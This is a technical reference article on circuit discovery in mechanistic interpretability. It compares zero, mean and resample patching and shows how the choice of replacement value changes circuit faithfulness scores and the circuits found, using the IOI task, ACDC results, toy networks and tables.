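# Zero patching and mean patching in circuit discovery, and how circuits hold up when the patching domain is widened

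## What is a circuit, and how does patching find one?

Circuit discovery is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. A large network has many thousands of parts, and most of them may contribute little to any one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Circuit discovery looks for a small group of parts that accounts for the behaviour. Researchers usually overwrite the internal values of all the other parts while the network runs, and check whether the output stays close to the original. The simplest replacement values are zeros or averages, and the result can depend on which values they choose.

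### The network as a graph

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of intermediate calculations, whose numerical results are called activations. To search for a circuit, researchers first represent the network as a directed graph. The nodes are components that researchers can keep or remove, and an edge runs from one component to another if the second uses the first's output. Researchers can also treat the edges as the components to keep or remove. In image networks, the components are often single neurons or convolutional filters. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, they are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately.

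Transformers have an unusually dense graph. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe the computation as a running total to which every component adds something. Leaving out biases and normalisation, layer *i* updates the total like this:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the total entering the layer, $\Delta_h$ is the contribution of attention head *h*, and $\Delta_{\text{mlp}}$ is the contribution of the MLP layer, which reads the total after the heads have added to it. A head in layer 9 therefore reads the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so the graph has an edge to it from each component in those layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, has about 32,000 edges by the count in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*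 (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim accounts for a behaviour. Everything outside the circuit is its complement. "Accounts for" is open to interpretation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial part of the full model's performance on a task. Under this definition, the circuit depends partly on how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and measure recovery.

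### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on circuits in language models comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). An IOI prompt mentions two people, repeats one of the names, and stops just before the other name should appear. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The matching control prompt puts three unrelated names into the same template: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so there is no single correct answer.

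Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts built from 15 templates and found that it gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and heads they call name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

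### One patched forward pass

Patching means overwriting activations during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. When the aim is to remove a component's contribution, researchers also call this ablation. The value they write in is the replacement value. A test of the IOI circuit with replacement values from the control prompt would go as follows:

1. Run the network on the control prompt (Gary, Nora, Naomi) and store the output of every attention head in the complement.
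2. Start a run on the original prompt (John, Mary, John).
3. At each head in the complement, discard the output and write in the stored one. At each head in the circuit, compute the output as usual from whatever arrives there.
4. Compare the final scores for "Mary" and "John" with those of the unpatched network.

The circuit heads do not simply repeat what they did in the normal run. A late circuit head reads a sum in which some terms come from other circuit heads and still reflect John and Mary, while the terms from the complement now reflect Gary, Nora and Naomi. The head recomputes its output from this mixture. Nor can a circuit head affect the answer by way of a complement head any longer, because the complement's outputs are fixed. If the network still prefers "Mary", the circuit heads have carried the needed information without help from the other heads. (Wang and colleagues let the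 MLP layers run as normal, so their test concerns attention heads only.)

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the output of a patched run on input *x* as $f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha)$, where the components of circuit *C* compute as usual and the components outside it, $\overline{C}$, are fixed at the replacement values α. The full network's output is $f_G(x)$.

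### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the patched network reproduces the full network's output. For a task with one right and one wrong answer, the simplest measure uses logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next word before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference in the example is

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

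and a positive value means that the network prefers "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. With the complement patched, the average differed by 0.46. Researchers often report the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = 100 \times \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}}}$$

For the IOI circuit this comes to 87%. The figure exceeds 100% when the patched network favours the right name more strongly than the full network does, and it is negative when the patched network favours the wrong name. A variant in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of the empty circuit, with every component patched, from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so a circuit that does only as well as the empty one scores 0.

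Logit difference covers two words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole probability distribution over next words:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

*P* is the full network's distribution, *Q* is the patched network's, and the sum runs over all possible next words *t*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Conmy and colleagues prefer it for automated search because a search that maximises logit difference can produce a circuit that does the task more strongly than the full network. In one run of an early version of their algorithm, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

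The two measures are hard to translate into each other. When Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the IOI circuit as a list of 1,041 connections, its logit difference on their prompts was 3.24, about 79% of the full network's 4.11, and its KL divergence was 0.44. Whether 0.44 is small depends on what the divergence would be with nothing left of the network, so *MechRL* (2026) rescales it to give a perfect match a score of 1 and the empty circuit a score of 0. With any of these measures, somebody still has to decide how much difference is acceptable, and this limit is called the tolerance, written δ.

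### What breaks and what survives

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory patching. Exploratory patching usually overwrites one component at a time to see which change breaks the behaviour. Confirmatory patching overwrites everything outside a proposed circuit at once to see whether the behaviour survives, and only this test measures the circuit's faithfulness.

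Results from patching components one at a time do not carry over to patching them together. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well on IOI when they removed any single MLP layer except the first. When they removed all the later MLP layers together, the model could no longer do the task. Someone who had patched the layers only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the later ones were all dispensable.

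Redundancy is one reason for such results. Wang and colleagues found that removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this compensation is usually partial, so patching an important component still tends to have some effect, though the effect understates the component's importance.

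High faithfulness in confirmatory patching shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under a given patch, but not that the network uses nothing else. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one and patches the other will see perfect faithfulness and miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full network and checked that performance fell equally in both. Their circuit did well on random sets and on whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the logit differences of the circuit and the full network were as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original value.

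### Greedy removal

To find the smallest faithful circuit by brute force, one would have to test every subset of components. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small that is 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. Greedy removal makes the problem manageable by trying components one at a time. In the form that Hadad and colleagues give:

```
C ← all components, in a chosen order
for each component i in that order:
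    patch i together with everything already removed
    if the network is still faithful:
        remove i from C
return C
```

This takes one faithfulness test per component, and each test patches the whole current complement, so the final circuit has passed a confirmatory test. It may not be the smallest such circuit, because a component that was necessary when the loop reached it can become unnecessary after later removals. Hadad and colleagues show that repeating the loop until no removal succeeds gives a circuit in which every component is individually necessary, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. Even then, two components whose effects cancel out may both remain, since removing either one alone changes the output.

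ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, greedily removes connections (edges), working back from the output towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the signal along that edge with the signal from a control prompt. Other components that read from the same source still receive the normal signal. ACDC then measures the KL divergence from the full network, averaged over a set of prompts. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge patched permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

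The threshold τ limits how much divergence each removal can add, but it doesn't directly limit the total for the final circuit. The divergence starts at zero and each accepted removal adds less than τ, so after *k* removals the total is guaranteed only to be below *k*τ. With tens of thousands of edges, that guarantee is very weak, so researchers have to measure the finished circuit separately.

On IOI, with τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. At τ = 0.00398 it kept 443 edges, including some that involve heads absent from the manual circuit. Newer methods estimate the importance of edges from gradients, or use optimisation to learn which edges to switch off. They are often faster or more accurate, but ACDC remains in use. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five language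 models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Why the order of removal matters

Greedy removal never revisits a component that it has removed, so what it keeps can depend on where it starts. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a small transformer in which two heads, with outputs *x* and *y*, feed an OR gate:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With both heads at 1, the gate outputs 1. Replacing *x* with zero leaves the output at 1, so the search removes the first head. Replacing *y* with zero as well drops the output to 0, so the search keeps the second head. If it had tested the heads in the reverse order, it would have kept the first one instead. Neither result includes both heads, although the gate takes both as inputs. The result also depends on the replacement value, because with 1 instead of 0 the search would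 have removed both heads.

The effect also occurs outside toy examples. In experiments on induction (copying a pattern from earlier in the text), Conmy and colleagues got better results when they visited each layer's heads in increasing order of index, though this order has no obvious meaning for the computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on samples of the same kind of prompt and obtained circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable. They attribute this to redundant pathways, of which greedy removal keeps only some.

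Some researchers try to reduce the dependence on order. *LAWFUL* (2026) repeats the removal step under eight random orderings and keeps the smallest result. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines ACDC with a reverse version that writes normal activations into a run on the control prompt, to recover both inputs of gates like the one above. Neither method makes the circuit unique. Chen and colleagues searched by optimisation instead of greedy removal, with a penalty for reusing edges, and found two subgraphs of GPT-2 small that both solved IOI with 100% accuracy. The subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. A circuit found by any of these procedures is best read as one of possibly many faithful subsets.

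### Six choices in a patching experiment

Besides the order of removal, researchers have to settle how to patch. Miller and colleagues describe a patching experiment by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or finer features |
| Type of component | A node, an edge, or a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zeros, a mean, the activation from another input, or noise |
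| Token positions | Every position in the text, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Overwrite a normal run to destroy the behaviour, or write normal activations into a control run to restore it |
| Set | Patch the circuit, or patch its complement |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers on these six choices and found no two that agreed on all of them. For example, Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by patching heads with mean values at specified positions, while Conmy and colleagues patched edges at all positions with activations from another input. Such differences can change the faithfulness score of the same circuit, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

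The rest of this reference is about which replacement value to use. Researchers have to choose one, because even deleting a component amounts to setting its output to zero.

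## What does zero patching remove that mean patching keeps?

Zero patching overwrites a component's activation with zeros, and mean patching overwrites it with the component's average activation over a chosen dataset. Either way, later layers receive a value that no longer depends on the prompt. Zero patching also removes the part of the activation that is the same on every input, which mean patching keeps.

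### A mean plus a deviation

Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on input *x*, and let *D* be the dataset that a researcher averages over. Then

$$a(x) = \mu + d(x), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[a(x')]$$

The mean μ is the same on every input. The deviation $d(x)$ varies with the input and averages to zero over *D*. Zero patching deletes both terms, while mean patching deletes only the deviation.

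Suppose a later component multiplies this activation by a fixed weight $w$. Zero patching changes the product by $-w\mu - w\,d(x)$, and mean patching changes it by $-w\,d(x)$. If the activation is constant across the dataset, $d(x)$ is always zero and mean patching has no effect. Greedy removal with mean patching will therefore always remove a component whose activation is constant, however heavily later layers depend on it. Greedy removal with zero patching will keep that component if losing $w\mu$ moves the output outside the tolerance. If $\mu$ is zero, the two methods are the same.

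In this linear case, mean patching also does the least damage on average. The squared change in what the later component reads, averaged over *D*, is

$$\text{zero: } w^2\mu^2 + w^2\,\text{Var}(a) \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } w^2\,\text{Var}(a)$$

and no other fixed value gives a smaller average than the mean does. Individual inputs can go the other way. If a component averages 0.5 but has an activation of 0.1 on some input, then zero is the closer value there. The result also does not carry over to networks in general, because their later layers are usually nonlinear.

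In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case of a large mean with a small deviation. In Llama 2, a 2023 family of language models, a few numbers in the running total between layers are thousands of times larger than the median and barely change with the input. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the largest averaged about 2,557 over 100 stretches of text, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues overwrote these numbers in the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as normal. The table gives the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks.

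| Value written in | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (model unchanged) | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

When they zeroed the same number of ordinary-sized activations, performance did not drop. They conclude that the massive activations work as biases, constants that a layer adds regardless of the input. Circuit searches do not usually treat single activations in the running total as components, but zeroing whichever component writes the massive activations would presumably do similar damage.

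Other units matter because their activations deviate from the mean. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the units in seven language models that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They zeroed the top 1% and measured how often the models still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% when they zeroed random units. Accuracy also fell more than for random units when they used means instead of zeros, so losing a constant cannot fully explain the drop.

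Zero patching and mean patching delete exactly the same information about the input, because the mean μ, like zero, is the same on every input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can lower performance. It can delete information about the input, or it can insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. Spoofing may make later layers treat the input like a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. If zeros do more damage than means, the extra damage comes from spoofing, so it isn't evidence that the component computed anything about the prompt. It may still be a reason to keep the component in the circuit, depending on what the circuit is for.

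### A network with three units

A small example shows how the two values can lead to different circuits. The network has two inputs and three units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = 3, \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \quad \text{output} = 2h_1 + h_2 + h_3$$

On the reference input (1, 0.4), the units have activations of 1, 3 and 0.4, and the output is 5.4. The mean activations over the dataset are 0.2, 3 and 0.5. The tolerance is 0.5, and greedy removal tries $h_3$, then $h_2$, then $h_1$. Each row below includes the removals that the search accepted in the rows above it.

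| Unit to remove | With zeros | With means |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5.0, off by 0.4: remove | 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5, off by 0.1: remove |
| $h_2$ | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.0, off by 3.4: keep | 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5, off by 0.1: remove |
| $h_1$ | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3.0, off by 2.4: keep | 0.4 + 3 + 0.5 = 3.9, off by 1.5: keep |

Zero patching returns $\{h_1, h_2\}$, while mean patching returns only $\{h_1\}$, because $h_2$ has a large mean and no deviation from it. This means $h_2$ doesn't help explain why the output changes from one input to another. But an explanation of where the number 5.4 comes from should include $h_2$, since it supplies more than half of it.

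The circuit $\{h_1\}$ is faithful only when the patch supplies part of its output. The output is 5.5, of which $h_1$ contributes 2 and the averages written in for $h_2$ and $h_3$ contribute 3.5. The smaller circuit is therefore a simpler network that does the same job only if the stored averages count as part of it.

Mean patching does not always give the smaller circuit. Suppose a researcher keeps the same network and reference input but averages over a different dataset, on which $h_3$ has a mean of 1. Replacing $h_3$ then gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which is off by 0.6, so the search keeps it. The search then removes $h_2$, keeps $h_1$, and returns $\{h_1, h_3\}$. Zero patching still returns $\{h_1, h_2\}$, so the two circuits are now the same size but differ in one unit.

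### Zeroing as removal

Zeroing is older than circuit discovery, and in some of its earlier uses it corresponded to actually deleting part of a network. Researchers who prune a network delete units to make it smaller while keeping its performance about the same. Deleting a filter is numerically the same for the next layer as setting the filter's output to zero. For attention heads, researchers often call the operation head masking, where they multiply each head's output by 1 to keep it or by 0 to remove it.

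Interpretability researchers adopted the same operation to find out what units do. Li and Janson's list of papers that use zeros includes two from 2019, by Baan and colleagues and by Lakretz and colleagues, and Olsson and colleagues' 2022 work on induction heads. Lakretz and colleagues removed units from a recurrent language model to find the ones responsible for number agreement. The earliest paper Li and Janson list for means is by Ghorbani and Zou, from 2020. In circuit work on transformers, zeros soon became less common. Of the seven earlier papers that Miller and colleagues compared, none used zeros, only the IOI paper used means, and the other six used activations from another input.

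Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared zeros and means directly. To measure how much trained image networks rely on individual units, they removed more and more units and tracked the accuracy. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the units were feature maps, each the output of one filter across the whole image. They replaced the maps with either zeros or their average value at each position. Zeros reduced accuracy significantly less than means did, and they used zeros for all their other experiments.

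This is the opposite of what the linear calculation would suggest. A plausible explanation, which they did not test, is that their networks apply ReLU in every layer except the last. A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative, so later layers have received zeros from it many times during training. But the average of a feature map that responds to wheels, for example, is a faint response at every position in the image, which no single photograph produces. When many maps are set to their averages, later layers receive many of these faint responses at once.

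Morcos and colleagues measured the accuracy of one kind of image network and were not looking for circuits. Their experiment still shows that mean patching is not always less disruptive than zero patching.

### Is zero a special value?

The usual complaint about zero patching is that zero is arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean patching "slightly more principled" because an activation of zero has no special meaning. One can see what this amounts to by rewriting the three-unit network. Let $h_2$ output 0 instead of 3, and add the 3 at the end:

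$$\text{output} = 2h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + 3$$

The network computes the same function as before, but zero patching now removes $h_2$ and returns $\{h_1\}$. The same change is possible for any component whose output goes into a sum, by subtracting a constant from the activation and adding it back in the bias of whatever receives it. This shifts the activation relative to zero, so it can change the zero-patched circuit without changing the network's function. Mean patching gives the same circuit in every version, because the mean shifts by the same constant as the activation. If the constant is the activation's mean, zero patching and mean patching are the same.

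Hadad and colleagues repeat a related objection from earlier work, that the network may never have received a zero in that place during training. The unit $h_2$ outputs 3 on every input, so training never shaped how a later layer responds to a 0 from it. Wang and colleagues report that zero patching gave noisy results on IOI. They suspect that later components rely on the average activation as an implicit bias, much like the massive activations in Llama 2.

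Zero patching is also poor at isolating a single task. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", whose activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that it is about the Colosseum, and that it states a fact about a location. Zeroing a component harms the model's output if the component matters for any of these. A circuit found with zero patching may therefore include many components for reading English, even if the researcher only wanted to know how the model recalls a landmark's location.

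Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Zero patching is the right test for what it would take to rebuild the behaviour from nothing, since that includes the machinery for reading English. It runs the circuit without the separate average vectors that mean patching supplies for every component outside it. Those vectors can supply part of the behaviour, as the averages for $h_2$ and $h_3$ did above.

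Zero patching also has the practical advantage of not requiring a dataset. Two research groups that zero the same components of the same model on the same prompt will get the same result. With mean patching, they would also need to share their data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses zeros for inputs that have no contrasting input.

Zero is also less arbitrary for some components than for others. A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off. An attention head has no such off state, because its output is a weighted sum of vectors and there is no reason for that sum to be zero on ordinary text. Some networks are also trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. *Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations of a network by swapping activations between inputs, concedes that zeros are slightly more reasonable for these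 networks, but adds that researchers rarely know how they deal with the missing activations.

### What the mean keeps depends on the dataset

Mean patching requires choosing which prompts to average over. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used control prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over the IOI prompts themselves would have kept too much useful information. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average would still contain the information that a name has occurred twice.

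Suppose an idealised head outputs 1 if a name has occurred twice and 0 otherwise. On IOI prompts it always outputs 1, so its average there is 1. Patching with this average changes nothing, and a greedy search would remove the head even though the task depends on what it detects. Over the control prompts its average is 0, so patching with that value removes the signal, and the search would keep the head.

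The dataset used for averaging determines which part of an activation counts as μ in the formula. Averaging over the task's own prompts doesn't distinguish the constant unit $h_2$ from the idealised head, since neither varies there. But $h_2$ would be constant on any dataset, whereas the head is constant only because every task prompt has a repeated name. Averaging over a dataset that differs from the task in one respect separates the two cases. The task prompts' deviations from this mean no longer average to zero, so the patch can remove something that all the task prompts share.

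Wang and colleagues also computed a separate average for each of their 15 templates. Their components were heads at particular positions in the text, and the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a name in another, so an average over all templates would mix the two. Within a template, each position has the same grammatical role, so the average preserves the grammar and loses only the identity of the names and other details that vary. The replacement value therefore still depends partly on the input, through the template the prompt came from. The method also requires templates. In ordinary text, positions do not line up between passages, so an average for "the seventh word" has little meaning. A researcher can average over all positions instead, but that mean loses whatever the component does only at some positions.

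Miller and colleagues point out that researchers also have to choose the size of the dataset. The error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. If a researcher spreads 100 prompts over 15 templates, each template gets six or seven, and its average will typically be off by about 40% of the activation's standard deviation. With a single prompt, the mean is just the activation on that prompt, so mean patching becomes resample patching.

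Researchers have a particular reason to use mean patching when they build circuits from sparse features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppose the task is to complete lines of Python code. Some features indicate that the text is Python and are active on every prompt. Under zero patching, the circuit has to include these features and every other feature needed to write Python, however general. Under mean patching, features outside the circuit keep their average activation, so the circuit can be limited to features that vary between prompts. Such a circuit does not explain how the model detects that the text is Python.

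Marks and colleagues set every feature outside the circuit to its mean at that token position. They similarly describe the model with every feature at its mean as having information about the task but not about the specific input, and their faithfulness score subtracts this baseline. On subject–verb agreement, which requires choosing between forms such as "is" and "are", about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. This count leaves out everything the averages supply. Marks and colleagues also excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, because early components respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different ones. The count is therefore not an estimate of how many features the model needs to produce a correct verb.

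### Averages that the network never produces

Even with a well-chosen dataset, the mean of a set of activations may not resemble any of them. In the three-unit example, $h_1$ has a mean of 0.2. If $x_1$ is 1 on a fifth of the dataset's inputs and negative on the rest, $h_1$ is always either 1 or 0, never 0.2. This does no harm in the example, because the output is a plain sum. But if a later unit switched on whenever $h_1$ was above 0.1, it would be on for a fifth of the inputs in the normal network and for all of them with $h_1$ set to its mean. Zero patching would set $h_1$ to the value it already has on most of the dataset.

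Because real activations have many dimensions, their mean can more easily fall between the values that occur. *Causal scrubbing* illustrates this with activations plotted in a plane, whose mean need not lie among them. For example, the output of a head that copies names represents one name on each prompt, but the average over many prompts is a blend that represents no name in particular. Later layers may treat the blend as the absence of a name, as the researcher hopes, or they may respond in a way that never occurs on real text.

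Patching several components to their means can also create a combination of activations that no input produces, even if each mean occurs on some input. Suppose one unit has activation *x* and another has $x^2$, with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their means are 1/2 and 1/3, but when the first unit is at 1/2, the second is at 1/4. A circuit test usually overwrites most of the network, so the full set of means almost certainly does not occur on any input. The same is true of setting all of those components to zero.

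*Causal scrubbing* also argues that such values can distort performance in either direction. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and the model outputs 11 on some inputs and 9 on others. Patching in an average that never occurs happens to add 1 to the output. The error doubles on the first group, so the component looks important, and disappears on the second, so the component looks harmful, though it may have been irrelevant to both. A faithfulness test compares the patched network with the full network, so the patch appears as a difference of 1 in both groups rather than as an improvement in one. The distortion remains, and a greedy search with a tolerance below 1 would keep the component even if it were irrelevant.

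Another objection to both zero patching and mean patching is that they hold the component at a fixed value, so they cannot show what happens when it varies in the wrong way. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a network trained with dropout that normally computes its answer from two modules, M1 and M2, and uses a third module, M3, only when dropout has switched M2 off. Suppose M2's activation averages zero, so that zero patching and mean patching are the same. Patching M2 then has the same effect as dropout switching it off. M3 takes over, performance hardly falls, and M2 appears to do nothing. If a researcher instead replaced M2's activation with its activation on another input, M3 would stay inactive and the answer would get significantly worse.

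## How much do circuits and their scores change with the replacement value?

The replacement value can affect both the faithfulness score of a given circuit and which circuit the search returns. A study that switches the value in both the search and the faithfulness test at once mixes these two effects.

The three-unit network from the previous section shows how to separate them. Greedy removal returned $\{h_1, h_2\}$ with zeros and $\{h_1\}$ with means. The table gives the difference between each circuit's output and the full network's output of 5.4, testing each circuit with both zeros and means.

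| Circuit | Tested with zeros | Tested with means |
|---|---|---|
| $\{h_1, h_2\}$, found with zeros | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $\{h_1\}$, found with means | 3.4 | 0.1 |

Each row is a circuit, and each column is the replacement value used to test it. A researcher who tests each circuit only with the value used to find it gets 0.4 and 0.1, and doesn't learn that the smaller circuit fails badly with zeros. The two circuits tie when tested with means, so that test gives no reason to include $h_2$.

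### The same circuit under mean and resample patching

Miller and colleagues retested three circuits that other researchers had published. They varied whether they replaced activations with means or with activations from another prompt, whether they patched nodes or edges, and whether they patched all token positions or only some. They did not test replacement with zeros on these circuits.

The first circuit was for IOI. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the logit difference when they used means over about seven control prompts per template. Miller and colleagues found that resample patching gave systematically lower scores than mean patching. The difference was statistically significant when they patched heads (p = 0.00001) but not edges.

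The score also rose steadily as they averaged over more control prompts, so the figure of 87% depends partly on how many Wang and colleagues used. The rise fits the lower scores under resample patching, since a mean over a single prompt is a resample patch. A plausible reason for both results is that an average over a few prompts still contains information about the names in them, which can interfere with the circuit, while a larger average dilutes that information.

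The second circuit completes Python documentation in a transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers. The prompt lists a function's arguments and describes the first few in order, and the model has to name the next one. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the correct name gets the highest logit. When Miller and colleagues patched edges, mean activations gave much better scores than activations from another prompt. The circuit's discoverers had also used activations from another prompt, but had patched heads instead of edges. Miller and colleagues suggest that the discoverers might have trusted the circuit less if they had patched edges with those activations, and more if they had patched edges with means.

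The difference was largest for the third circuit, which comes from the language model Pythia-2.8B and recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Each control prompt names an athlete from a different sport. With resample patching, the circuit gave the correct sport on 0% of prompts, far below its score with mean patching.

This happens because mean patching removes the evidence about the athlete's sport, while resample patching replaces it with evidence for a wrong sport, which the circuit then has to outweigh. When the whole model was patched with means, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. When the whole model was patched with activations from the control prompt, it was right 0% of the time. The circuit's failure under resample patching doesn't refute the original research, which aimed to locate where the model recalls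 the fact and not to find a complete circuit.

### Differences that do not come from the replacement value

Some of the changes that Miller and colleagues measured come from whether heads or edges were patched, not from the replacement value. Patching the heads outside a circuit leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including connections that are not part of the circuit. Patching the edges outside the circuit cuts those connections too.

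For IOI, this change raised the score. The median was well over 100% with edges patched at the specified positions, so the additional connections together must have been lowering the model's preference for the correct name. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a large effect in the opposite direction on a copying task. Keeping every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, rather than only the edges ACDC had selected, made their circuits up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

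The choice of what to patch has a correct answer, unlike the choice between means and activations from another prompt. Miller and colleagues recommend patching edges if the circuit is a set of edges. Wang and colleagues specified connections but tested heads, so the 87% score is for a larger circuit than the one they proposed. Similarly, researchers who specify token positions should test the circuit at those positions. When Miller and colleagues did this for the documentation circuit, its scores were low, which suggests that a significant part of its computation happens at positions its discoverers left out.

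The way researchers average the score matters as well. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then calculated the percentage. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the patched network's are 3 and 1. The two methods give

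$$\frac{(3 + 1)/2}{(4 + 0.1)/2} \approx 98\% \qquad\qquad \frac{75\% + 1000\%}{2} \approx 538\%$$

The second prompt dominates because the full network's output barely favors either answer on it. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some prompts. They also found higher scores when the repeated name comes first, as in the John and Mary example, than when it comes second.

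### Searching with zeros or with another input

Conmy and colleagues tested whether the replacement value also changes which circuit a search finds. They ran ACDC and subnetwork probing (SP), which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, with both zeros and activations from a control prompt. They varied the settings to get circuits of different sizes and compared these with a reference circuit for each task. Their score, the area under the ROC curve, combines how many of the reference edges a search finds with how many other edges it wrongly includes. A score of 1 means perfect recovery.

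Besides IOI and Python documentation, their tasks included "greater-than", where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Two more tasks used Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program rather than train, so they know what every part does. One outputs the proportion of x's in the text so far, and the other reverses a list.

| Task | ACDC, other input | ACDC, zeros | SP, other input | SP, zeros |
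|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Tracr, proportion of x's | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

Zero patching does worse on all three language tasks and better on both Tracr tasks. But researchers found the reference circuits for the language tasks by patching with means or with other inputs, while the Tracr references, as Miller and colleagues point out, contain the edges that the model needs under zero patching. In every row, the value that does better is the one closer to the method behind the reference circuit. The table shows that the replacement value strongly affects which edges a search finds, but not which value finds the right ones.

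The gap also depends on what the search optimises. The language scores above come from searches that used KL divergence. When ACDC used each task's own measure instead, it scored slightly higher on greater-than with zeros (0.491) than with activations from the other input (0.461).

Comparisons without a reference circuit are mixed. On the documentation task, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with both values at the same threshold:

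| | Full model | Found with another input | Found with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,377 | 98 | 177 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.67 | 3.35 |
| Logit difference | 0.48 | 0.32 | −2.90 |

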